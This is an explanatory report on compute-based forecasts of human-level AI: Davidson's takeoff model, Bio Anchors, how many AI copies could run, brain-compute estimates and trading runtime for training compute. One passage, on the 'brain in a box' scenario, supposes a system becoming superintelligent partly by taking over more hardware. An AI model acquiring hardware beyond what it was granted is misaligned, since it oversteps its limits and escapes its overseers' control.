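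A low training requirement limits the gap in training compute between AI that could readily do 20% of tasks and human-level AI. Davidson judged that a run of about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, 300 times larger than the largest of the time, still wouldn't reach the 20% level. The gap is therefore at most nine orders of magnitude if human-level AI needs 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, at most four if it needs 10³¹, and at most two if it needs 10²⁹.

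Within that ceiling, the size of the gap is mostly guesswork. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, but he thought anything from one to eight was possible. His shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), supports a small gap by noting that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model three times larger takes about ten times as much compute to train. If chimps couldn't do 20% of human tasks even after training for them, one order of magnitude might be enough to go from 20% of tasks to all of them. Differences between people also suggest a small gap, since a brain 10% larger is associated with about five extra IQ points, though Davidson admitted that extrapolating this to a brain ten times larger was heroic.

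The gap could be large because AI is far better at some kinds of work than others. It could automate tasks with plenty of training data and easily checked answers decades before the rest. Davidson pointed out that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, most of them in farming, by methods that came nowhere near automating the others. The gap also depends on horizon length. If feedback every ten seconds is enough to train AI for 20% of tasks but the rest need feedback over a month, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude. This argument seems a better guide than the brain comparisons, which, as Davidson conceded, treat intelligence as a single scale and so can't account for uneven abilities.

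The speed depends on how many more of the existing chips developers can take over. Spending on the largest training run equals the world's total spending on AI chips multiplied by the training share, the fraction that goes to that run. Total spending can't grow very quickly because new chip factories take years to build, and Davidson expected it to double about every three years. The training share can rise much faster, since a developer only has to outbid other users. He thought it would grow about threefold a year once investors recognized AI's value, which he assumed would happen when AI could do 6% of tasks. (The growth rate he gives alongside this, 72% compounded continuously, is closer to a doubling, and his later arithmetic fits the doubling better.) When he wrote, he thought the share could rise by three or four orders of magnitude, but that by 2030 it would only have room to rise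 by one or two.

If human-level AI needs little compute, the training share will still be small when AI first becomes economically important, so developers can scale up quickly for several years. If it needs a lot, they will already have raised the share close to its limit to reach 20% automation. Davidson's simplest calculation, which leaves out any help from AI itself, has effective compute growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising and 0.4 afterwards. If the share can rise tenfold, a gap of two orders of magnitude takes about three years to cross, and a gap of four takes about eight because the share reaches its limit partway through.

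Davidson's argument reverses Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion that an early, hardware-limited arrival would be gradual, because his developer can keep scaling by taking a larger share of existing chips instead of waiting for better ones. The surplus he describes is therefore a training overhang of the kind Jones described, and it would exist even if the finished model needed a lot of compute to run.

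If the training requirement is held fixed, a smaller gap means AI that can help with research arrives later, which delays everything after it. When Davidson varied the gap in his model, shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three years. Arrival is both early and abrupt only when the training requirement itself is low.

### What the simulations gave

Davidson built these ideas into a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model, which Epoch AI coded. Its main addition is that AI speeds up its own development. If AI can do a share x of the tasks in some area, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more work on its tasks than people did, but the tasks left to people limit how much that helps. Davidson's best guess is that output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x)³. By this estimate, automating 20% of tasks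 multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2, and automating half multiplies it by 2 to 8. He applied the same reasoning to research on chips and software, with extra limits for equipment and for the compute that experiments need.

Modelling investment more carefully than in the simple calculation lengthened the estimated takeoff from about 8 years to about 12, and adding automation shortened it to about 5. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range between a value that slows takeoff and one that speeds it up. He did this once with a training requirement based on Cotra's anchors, with a median near 10³⁶ FLOP for 2020 algorithms, and once with a median near 10³¹, to test the case where human-level AI is much easier to develop.

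| | Median requirement near 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement near 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation possible: median year | 2043 | 2034 |
| 10th percentile | 2030 | 2027 |
| 90th percentile | 2100 or later | 2055 |
| Takeoff, whole economy: median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Takeoff, AI research and chip design: median | 4.3 years | 3.7 years |

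In Davidson's model, lowering the compute requirement by five orders of magnitude brings full automation forward by about ten years, or about two years per order of magnitude, which is close to the rate in Bio Anchors. The median takeoff for the whole economy becomes about 40% shorter. For software and hardware research the reduction is only about 14%, and at the fast end of the range takeoff gets slightly longer. Davidson assumed that this research is easier to automate than most work, so much of the research takeoff has already happened by the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy. His model therefore gives good support to the claim that a lower requirement makes takeoff more abrupt for the economy as a whole, but much weaker support for the same claim about AI laboratories.

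He also varied each input between its extremes while holding the others fixed. The training compute requirement had the largest effect on takeoff speed, ahead of the effective FLOP gap and the penalty for adding more researchers to the same problem. The result is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of that requirement, and Cotra's anchors for it span 13 orders of magnitude.

The model leaves out delays in deploying AI and any shortage of data, and it assumes that capability improves smoothly as effective compute grows. Davidson adjusted for this by hand, expecting takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulations. He also added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff under one year, because progress might come in jumps. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gave a 25% chance of a takeoff under one year with a median compute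 requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, and 40% with 10³¹. He described his probabilities as not robust and still changing.

All these figures describe what AI could do. Davidson expected that, if people kept control of the systems, actual use of AI would take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers resist replacement, and people would be cautious about handing over decisions.

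### The small part that copies play

In principle, a shortage of copies could slow takeoff. Davidson counted a share of tasks as automatable only when there was enough hardware to replace everyone who did them, so a system that could do every job but existed in only a few hundred copies wouldn't qualify. His model tracks the compute available for running AI, and he found that this compute is "rarely a bottleneck to automation".

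His best guesses are that training takes 10³⁶ FLOP and running one copy takes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The training compute could therefore run one copy for 10²⁰ seconds, or about 10 trillion copies at once over the four months that training lasts. That is more than a thousand copies for every person alive. Better algorithms lower both requirements, and the number of copies stays the same if they fall together. A tenth as many copies would still be far more than enough to replace every worker. So the length of takeoff in the model depends on how quickly AI becomes able to do the remaining tasks, and a bigger overhang wouldn't shorten it, except in one extension where weaker systems make up for less training by thinking longer.

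This argument is easily confused with the copy-counting argument because both start from the compute needed for training. Davidson's argument depends on being able to run enough copies, and nearly all published estimates of how many could run after a large training run are high enough. It would fail if the first systems needed so much compute to run that hardware limited how many people they could replace.

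The number of copies matters much more after AI reaches human level. Davidson expected superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to follow human-level AI in less than a year unless people chose to slow down. Human researchers were already doubling the quality of AI software roughly every year. He expected a developer with human-level AI to have enough copies to increase the cognitive work going into software research more than tenfold, except perhaps if the training requirement was below about 10²⁸ FLOP. He therefore expected the first doubling after human-level AI to take a month or less, and thought later doublings would more likely than not be even faster.

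The estimate of one month is the weakest step. Davidson's model includes a penalty for parallel research, so ten times the labour gives less than ten times the progress, and a twelvefold speed-up needs a workforce far more than ten times as large. The copies might supply that many workers. But large training runs take months, so researchers, human or AI, couldn't finish one in that time. The gains would have to come from smaller experiments or from getting more out of an existing model. Davidson listed both retraining and the cost of experiments as possible bottlenecks, and still expected superintelligence within a year.

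### How the forecasts have held up

The dates in these reports are forecasts from 2020 and 2023, and they already look too late. Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that a median in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, and that most current estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He thought the framework had done well, because progress since 2020 had come mainly from more compute, and Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts of spending and the price of compute had been close.

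The large error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI's later data showed about 3 times. She had relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that by 2019 the best networks needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because nobody could yet optimise directly for a transformative model. Keeping it at 16 months would have given about 1.7 times a year, so most of the error came from the evidence she started with. Alexander explained that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones, and matching an old image classifier had become an easy problem.

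Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist noticed this at the time and warned that the whole forecast could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the model was overconfident because she had used single values where she should have used ranges. Alexander agreed, since she had put less than a 10% chance on human-level AI arriving as early as the current median.

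Davidson had inherited the same slow rate for algorithmic progress. Alexander reported that John Crox reran Davidson's Full Takeoff Model in 2025 with Epoch's figures and got human-level AI in about 2030. Effective compute had been growing 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Alexander attributed to Cotra and Davidson. *Takeoff speeds update*, a post that also puts Epoch's data into Davidson's model, gives growth of about 12-fold a year, compared with an original assumption of about 2.5-fold. The 2.5-fold figure matches the product of Cotra's own rates after 2025. The post's mean date for full automation is 2030, and its conservative case is 2035. In both comparisons, the annual growth factor was several times what the forecasts assumed.

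*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that participants in the XPT forecasting tournament gave input values that, in Cotra's model, implied an earlier arrival date than they themselves expected. They may have allowed for obstacles that the model leaves out, or they may have been inconsistent.

Epoch AI's later *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress much as Cotra did, but it uses neural network scaling laws, rather than a comparison with the brain, to bound the training requirement. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces Davidson's model and Epoch's later GATE model back to Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

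Nobody has yet measured the training requirement. Alexander thought the shortest-horizon anchor could be ruled out, because AI systems were already completing tasks that take people hours and still weren't human-level. That inference is weak, since Cotra's horizon measures how much experience training needs before feedback arrives, and a model can learn to do an hour's work from much quicker feedback. Alexander also found that the forecast barely changed when he kept only the anchor he considered most plausible, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days.

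Faster input growth shortens takeoff for any given gap. If inputs grow 10.7-fold a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes just under four years to cross without any help from AI, about half as long as in Davidson's simple calculation. But some of the recent growth may have come from giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips, which can't continue for long. If developers reach 20% automation that way, they will have less room to scale up afterwards, so human-level AI could arrive early without a fast takeoff.

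## Whether a lower training requirement leaves more copies or fewer

If human-level AI takes less compute to train, it should arrive sooner, but it seems that fewer copies could run at first because the developer would have a smaller cluster. Under Chinchilla scaling, cutting training compute a hundredfold means that the chips used for training can afterwards run only a tenth as many copies.

The developer's chips are only part of the world's supply, though. Other chips could run copies too, if the developer rents them or somebody steals the trained parameters. The number of copies that all the world's AI chips could run is:

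worldwide copies = copies the training cluster can run ÷ training share

If the training cluster holds 1% of the world's chips and can run a million copies, all the chips together could run 100 million. A lower training requirement reduces the number of copies the cluster can run and may also reduce its share of the world's chips. The worldwide total rises only if the share falls by a larger proportion than the number of copies.

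### A hundredfold reduction, worked two ways

The worked cases here are this report's own calculations. They use the copy-count formula and assume ten tokens a second per copy, four months of training, and chips running at full rated speed. They start from a global AI compute stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, a round figure in line with recent estimates, and a training requirement of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size occupies 300,000 H100s, a training share of 1.5% of the stock. The same cluster can run 4.2 million copies, so the whole stock could run 280 million.

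If the requirement falls to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the stock stays the same, training takes only 3,000 H100s, or 0.015% of the stock, and those chips can run 420,000 copies. Dividing 420,000 by that share gives 2.8 billion copies worldwide, ten times as many as before. The developer's own chips run fewer copies, but the worldwide total rises because each copy uses a tenth as much compute. In practice, memory would probably keep the total well below 2.8 billion, since each chip would have to hold about 140 copies.

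This calculation fits a world where AI is held back by missing ideas, as in Shulman and Sandberg's software-limited case. There, a lower training requirement reduces the compute each copy needs but doesn't bring human-level AI sooner, because compute doesn't determine when it arrives.

The result reverses if compute is the bottleneck. Suppose developers already know the method, always use 1.5% of the world's chips for their largest training run, and train human-level AI as soon as that run is big enough. If training requires 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, they can do it when the global stock is only 200,000 H100-equivalents. Their cluster again has 3,000 chips and can run 420,000 copies, but the whole stock can run only 28 million, a tenth of the original 280 million, because each copy still needs a tenth of the compute but there is a hundredth of the hardware.

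In both calculations, the number of copies follows the same rule:

worldwide copies ∝ global AI compute stock ÷ √(training compute)

A hundredfold lower training requirement therefore leaves the number of copies unchanged if it brings AI forward to a time when the stock of compute is ten times smaller. If the difference in stock is smaller than that, there will be more copies, and if it is larger, there will be fewer.

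### When early arrival and a large population coincide

The training share wouldn't stay fixed in a real race to build human-level AI. In Davidson's simplest calculation, it in effect doubles every year until it reaches a limit, while chip spending and the compute each dollar buys both double about every three years and algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 2.2 years. Together, these make the effective compute of the largest run grow a little more than fourfold a year.

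At that pace, a hundredfold lower requirement brings human-level AI forward by about three years. The global stock of chips is then only about four times smaller, because much of the growth in the largest run would have come from taking a bigger share of existing chips. Each copy needs about a sixth as much compute to run, so the world could run roughly 1.4 times as many copies, which is close to no change given how rough the inputs are.

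If the training share has already reached its limit, the same reduction brings arrival forward by about six years. The stock of compute is about 15 times smaller by then, but each copy needs only about a quarter as much, so the population is about a quarter as large. Faster progress in algorithms narrows the difference. With the threefold annual improvement in Epoch AI's data, a lower requirement leaves about 1.3 times as many copies while the share is growing and half as many once it has stopped growing.

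Many copies can therefore run even when human-level AI arrives early, if developers still have room to take a bigger share of the world's chips, though the lower training requirement then adds few copies. It adds many more if somebody unexpectedly finds a method that needs much less training compute when large clusters already exist. Human-level AI then arrives years earlier than expected and can run on the hardware built for more compute-intensive methods. For example, a discovery that cut the requirement from 3 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the stock was 10 million H100-equivalents would allow 1.4 billion copies.

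A smaller population could still be large enough to matter. If each copy did as much work per hour as a person, 28 million copies running day and night would do the work of more than 100 million full-time employees. But the developer could run only 420,000 of them until it got more chips.

### If each copy costs the same to run

All of this assumes that a system that takes less compute to train also takes less to run. That is true if training takes less compute because the network is smaller. But it could also take less because the network learns more from each piece of text. The network could then have just as many parameters, and each copy would take as much compute to run as before.

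To test this, suppose that every human-level copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or one H100 at full rated speed, however much compute its training used. The table compares the results with the earlier ones, and the calculations are again this report's own.

| Assumption | Copies worldwide, 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP requirement | Copies worldwide, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Same stock, smaller models cheaper to run | 280 million | 2.8 billion |
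| Same training share, smaller models cheaper to run | 280 million | 28 million |
| Same stock, one H100 per copy | 20 million | 20 million |
| Same training share, one H100 per copy | 20 million | 200,000 |

If each copy needs a fixed amount of compute, a lower training requirement never increases the number of copies. If missing ideas determine when human-level AI arrives, the number stays the same. If compute determines it, the number falls by the same factor as the compute stock, which is 100 in the table and about four to 15 with Davidson's growth rates. The developer's own cluster could run 300,000 copies with the higher requirement but only 3,000 with the lower one.

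This explains the exception Davidson made to his forecast of very fast software progress after human-level AI. He said that if training takes less than about 10²⁸ FLOP, there may be too few copies to speed up research significantly. He didn't show how he got that threshold, but his other figures nearly reproduce it. A four-month run of 10²⁸ FLOP needs a 10²¹ FLOP/s cluster, which could run 100,000 copies at his central estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. He put the number of people working on software for the most advanced AI in the tens of thousands, so there would be at most about ten times as many copies as people. The cluster for a 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP run could run only 300 copies, fewer than the staff of a large laboratory.

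The exception disappears if the compute needed to run a copy follows from Chinchilla scaling, which gives about 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s for a GPT-4-sized model, some 1,400 times less than Davidson's central estimate. A model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP could then run as about 7.7 million copies on its training cluster. Davidson also expected the copies to need no sleep, to be superhuman at some tasks and perhaps to think much faster than people, so fewer than 100,000 might be enough. His warning is strong if human-level work takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but weak otherwise.

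### What the brain suggests about running costs

Nobody can measure how much compute a human-level AI needs to run before one exists, so researchers have turned to the human brain for estimates. The most detailed attempt is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software.

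He put most weight on an estimate built up from the brain's parts. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Carlsmith compared this with other methods. One starts with a part of the brain whose function AI can already approximate, such as some of the visual system, and scales up to the whole brain. He gave it less weight because nobody is sure of everything the visual cortex does, or how representative the retina is of the rest of the brain. Another uses the brain's energy consumption and Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets a minimum energy for erasing information, to find an upper limit on the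 computation needed to match the brain.

In a 2020 report, Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. At 10¹⁵, one H100 could in principle run a copy at human speed. At 10¹⁷, the top of his plausible range, each copy would need 100 H100s.

The range is wide enough to change the estimated number of copies by several orders of magnitude, and Carlsmith warned against using it to decide which real computers could match a person. He assumed that memory and communication between chips would never limit the calculation, which often isn't true. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the connections in his brain simulation, so his program regenerated the anatomy at every step. Carlsmith also suspected that the experts who agreed to talk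 to him leaned towards low estimates.

AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* compared communication instead, using a benchmark that measures how fast a computer can follow links through a large network. It estimated that the brain passes messages at a rate equivalent to 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links a second. The best computer on the benchmark at the time, the Sequoia supercomputer, reached 2.3 × 10¹³. By this measure, the brain was between about 1 and 30 times as powerful as Sequoia, and renting equivalent performance would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. This is hard to reconcile with running a human-level program on one chip, although the comparison assumes that such a program must move information around as much as the brain does.

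### The case that very little hardware is enough

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or better.

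These probabilities apply to a mature program, about three years after researchers widely know how to build one, so the first version could need far more hardware.

Byrnes used Carlsmith's method but chose lower inputs. He thought the evidence fitted 10¹⁴ synapses, each signalling about once every ten seconds, better than the higher figures. He also thought one FLOP per signal was enough. That gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, with 10¹⁴ as a conservative upper bound. An RTX 4090 can do about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

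Byrnes then argued that even this is probably too high, because a program can do what the brain does without simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude more work. Similarly, one programmer struggled to run an exact software copy of the Super Nintendo on a 3-gigahertz PC, although the console itself ran at about 3 megahertz. Less exact copies had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes guessed that writing the brain's algorithms sensibly for a chip might cut the compute needed by a factor of 100, but admitted that he hadn't justified the number.

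Other evidence also suggests that the brain's compute is an upper bound. Byrnes quoted Paul Christiano's observation that playing chess far better than any person takes much less compute than an insect's brain. Christiano thought it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, could outdo people at research. Science may differ from chess in this respect, however.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, thought a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes doubted this because the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory and is too slow to process a video feed in real time.

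Memory is the weakest part of the case. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, by comparing part of the cortex with a compressed language model. The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all of that information 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who was said to have memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes kept his probabilities the same, but the card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so a mind near the new limit wouldn't fit on it without further compression or slower storage.

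Training would also take little compute if AI learned as people do. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times the compute of one year of the engineer's work. The corresponding ratio for AI is several hundred million on Karnofsky's figures. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of what it took to train GPT-3. About six H100s could do that much computation in four months, if the system could take in experience 60 times faster than a child.

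Those six chips could then run only about 60 copies, while the 20 million H100-equivalents in the worked cases could run 200 million. So nearly all the potential copies would be on hardware belonging to people who didn't build the first system. Byrnes expected the trained parameters to leak onto the dark web sooner or later. He also gave little weight to the argument that building human-level AI early would limit the overhang, because he thinks the overhang already exists.

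Carl Shulman has offered an explanation for the difference between 20 and several hundred million. A network as large as the brain might learn best from millions of years of experience, but a human lifetime provides only a few decades. Byrnes thought there was some truth in this but doubted that it was most of the explanation. If Shulman is right, an AI developer with plenty of data would do better to train a smaller network for longer. Each copy would then need less compute to run, and the training cluster could run far more than 60 copies.

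*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses an older scenario, "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team using very little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. If a few chips are enough to build such a system, the sudden change would have to come mainly from the system improving its own software or taking over more hardware, since 60 copies are too few to transform much by working ordinary jobs.

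### How much the replies weaken the case

Jacob Cannell, who had argued that training human-level AI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory, disputed the single-PC estimate in the discussion under Byrnes's post. He pointed out that a graphics card reaches its rated speed only when multiplying large matrices with few zeros. The brain's connections are sparse, so a card imitating them would waste most of its work on zeros. He estimated that about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be needed. Reading 10¹⁴ connections from memory fast enough would also take about 100 RTX 4090s.

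Byrnes answered that a program needn't store every connection separately, because many of them hold the same information. Cannell replied that compressed information usually takes more arithmetic to use. Byrnes tested this against GPT-3, which he thought does roughly the work of the brain's language areas. By his estimate, GPT-3 needed about a tenth as many FLOP as those areas, even though it stores its knowledge compactly. Cannell redid the comparison and found the two about equal, within the large uncertainty. Their figures give little support to the idea that thinking takes much more computation when knowledge is stored compactly, though the comparison depends on treating GPT-3 as equivalent to part of a brain.

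The need for 100 cards also matters less for a large population than for one copy. When many copies share the same parameters, a chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. But Byrnes thinks human-level AI will have to keep learning as it works. If every copy learned different things, they could no longer share all their parameters, and memory might limit the population more than arithmetic does. If each copy needed its own 100 gigabytes, it would take more than one H100, and the 200 million copies would fall to about 16 million.

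Even if a very efficient program is possible, the first human-level AI may need far more compute. Byrnes listed this among his own doubts, because researchers might miss a principle that saves the brain several orders of magnitude of compute and make up for it with more hardware. He also noted that 108 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for human-level AI five years after its first demonstration, or about 300 H100s per copy. Their definition of human level was easier to meet than his, and he suspected they expected no important new algorithms.

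He disagreed that the first system must barely fit on the world's biggest cluster. Researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, so a startup or university group might find a method that scales much better and reach human level on the hardware it had. This is possible, but somebody would probably have found such a profitable method already. Valuable ideas rarely go unnoticed for years, though wheels on suitcases did. Alexander also observed that AI progress since 2020 has come mainly from more compute, which makes it more likely that compute will determine when human-level AI arrives.

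Modest hardware requirements wouldn't guarantee a sudden takeoff. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* considers it unlikely that AI would go from one person's ability to a whole civilization's in days or hours. Modest requirements would make such a system easier to copy widely, but its ability would still depend on how much its algorithms could improve.

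## The argument that spare running compute is used up before human-level AI arrives

All the copy counts so far are based on the assumption that developers leave their spare capacity idle until they have trained a human-level system, but they could use it earlier. A model that falls short of human level on its first attempt may do better if it reasons at length, or makes a hundred attempts and submits the best one, and a developer with the hardware for millions of copies has enough compute to do that. A smaller training run might then be enough for human-level work, which would arrive sooner. But each human-equivalent copy would take far more compute, so fewer could run at first. Davidson made this argument in 2023. Its strength depends mostly on how much runtime compute it takes to make up for a given amount of missing training compute.

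### Ways to spend more compute on one task

The simplest method is longer reasoning. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so it can only work through a long problem by spreading the work over many tokens, writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. Researchers call this chain of thought, and they call models trained specifically to do it reasoning models.

Another method is to generate many answers and choose among them. This works best when the answers are easy to check. A computer can run a program against a set of tests, or check a formal proof line by line, and throw away every attempt that fails. Without such a check, the developer needs a second model to rate the answers, and some of its ratings will be wrong.

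Game programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, search through a tree of possible moves. AlphaZero runs its neural network once for each position it examines, so its runtime compute per move is proportional to the number of positions. Whoever runs the program can change that number after training.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero programs of many sizes and found a simple relationship between the compute used in training and the compute used during play. He had expected play to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, he thought this was because training has to improve play in every position the program might meet, while search only has to find a good move in the current position.

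### How much runtime compute replaces how much training

The result Davidson cites comes from OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). The researchers had GPT-3 models write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 school maths problems, then trained a second copy of the model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. On new problems, the model wrote 100 solutions, and the verifier scored them to find the best. Used this way, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 175-billion-parameter model trained to answer directly. The researchers compared the improvement to making the model 30 times larger.

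Every model in the family was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so training compute rises in proportion to model size. On that basis, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that training the larger model took 26 times as much compute as training the smaller one. Having the small model write 100 solutions and a verifier of the same size read them all takes about seven times as much compute as having the large model write one solution. About seven times the runtime compute therefore replaced 26 times the training compute.

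Most later measurements are less favourable. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a study for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated and extended Jones's experiment on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. For weak programs, it took about 40 times as much runtime compute to match a tenfold increase in training compute. For strong programs, 13 times as much runtime compute matched about a 40-fold increase in training compute. The tradeoff ended once a program played perfectly.

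Villalobos and Atkinson also analysed results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for competition programming problems. When AlphaCode may submit only ten answers per problem, extra attempts eventually stop helping because it is bad at picking which ones to submit. At best, about 28 times the runtime compute can replace a tenfold increase in training compute. With unlimited submissions, every extra attempt raises the chance that one is right. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that, when scores are close to perfect, a millionfold increase in runtime compute could replace a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. They had little confidence in this because they had extended the curve to twice the range of their data. Minerva, a language model for mathematics, also stopped improving with more samples, even when any correct answer among them counted.

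Their rule of thumb was that using 10 to 100 times the runtime compute cuts training compute by about a factor of ten for most language tasks. For tasks that break down into steps, 100 to 1,000 times the runtime compute could cut it by a factor of about 100. Combining methods helps when they work in different ways, as search and a change in model size do, but two methods that both run the model many times mostly interfere with each other. Overall, they didn't expect to save more than three or four orders of magnitude of training compute.

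Those estimates predate reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, written almost a year after OpenAI introduced o1, the first model of this kind, estimated how much more training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match one. The method has several steps:

- Take a family of ordinary models and fit a curve that relates their training compute to their scores on a benchmark.
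- Find the training compute at which that curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
- Divide by the training compute of the ordinary model on which the reasoning model was probably based.

On a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 scored as well as its likely predecessor GPT-4o would have with about nine times the training compute. Across several models and three science and maths benchmarks, estimates of this multiple ranged from 1 to 100 and centred on about ten. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones.

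Part of that gain comes from the extra training and part from longer thinking. Epoch AI separated the two using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and found that they contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold and the two parts multiply, longer thinking was worth about a threefold increase in training compute, but it used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. That is a poor return, though the estimate is uncertain because it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an earlier Claude with reasoning training added. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may make better use of long reasoning.

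| Setting | Training compute replaced | Extra runtime compute |
|---|---|---|
| School maths, 100 solutions and a verifier | 26 times | About 7 times |
| Hex, weak play | 10 times | 40 times |
| Hex, strong play | 40 times | 13 times |
| Competition programming, ten submissions | 10 times | 28 times |
| Competition programming, unlimited submissions (extrapolated) | 10,000 times | 1 million times |
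| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | About 3 times | 10 to 20 times |

The rates differ widely, and the most favorable come from narrow problems with definite answers. For broader work, a reasonable guess is that making up for each tenfold reduction in training compute takes between ten and a few hundred times as much runtime compute.

### Spending the surplus

Davidson's best guesses imply that about 10 trillion copies could run at the end of training, far more than a developer would need to replace the tens of thousands of people who work on software for the most advanced AI. He inferred that the developer would give up most of those copies to start earlier.

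A footnote to his report gives an example, in which the developer stops at a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of his 10³⁶ FLOP requirement. His figures follow from the size of the cluster:

- Over 10⁷ seconds, about four months, a run of 10³⁴ FLOP needs a cluster that works at 10²⁷ FLOP/s.
- At his estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per copy, that cluster has enough compute for 100 billion copies of a true human-level system.
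- The developer only has a weaker model. If it needs 100 times as much compute to do the same work, the cluster produces the output of 1 billion human-level copies.

The example assumes that 100 times as much runtime compute can make up for a training run 100 times too small. Elsewhere in the report, Davidson used a harsher assumption, that a training run 10 times too small needs 100 times as much runtime compute. The table extends his example to training runs of other sizes under both assumptions.

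| Training run | Human-equivalent copies, even exchange | Human-equivalent copies, harsher exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 1 billion | 10 million |
| 10³³ FLOP | 10 million | 10,000 |
| 10³² FLOP | 100,000 | 10 |

Each step down the table reduces the number of copies the developer can run, because the smaller cluster has a tenth of the compute and the weaker model uses it less efficiently. The developer could run a billion or more copies, roughly enough to replace the world's workers, at one or two orders of magnitude below the full requirement, and enough to replace the people who work on AI software at three or four below it. Davidson thought the trade could cut the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more. That agrees with these figures and with Villalobos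 and Atkinson's limit, though Davidson commented on drafts of their study, so the two estimates aren't independent.

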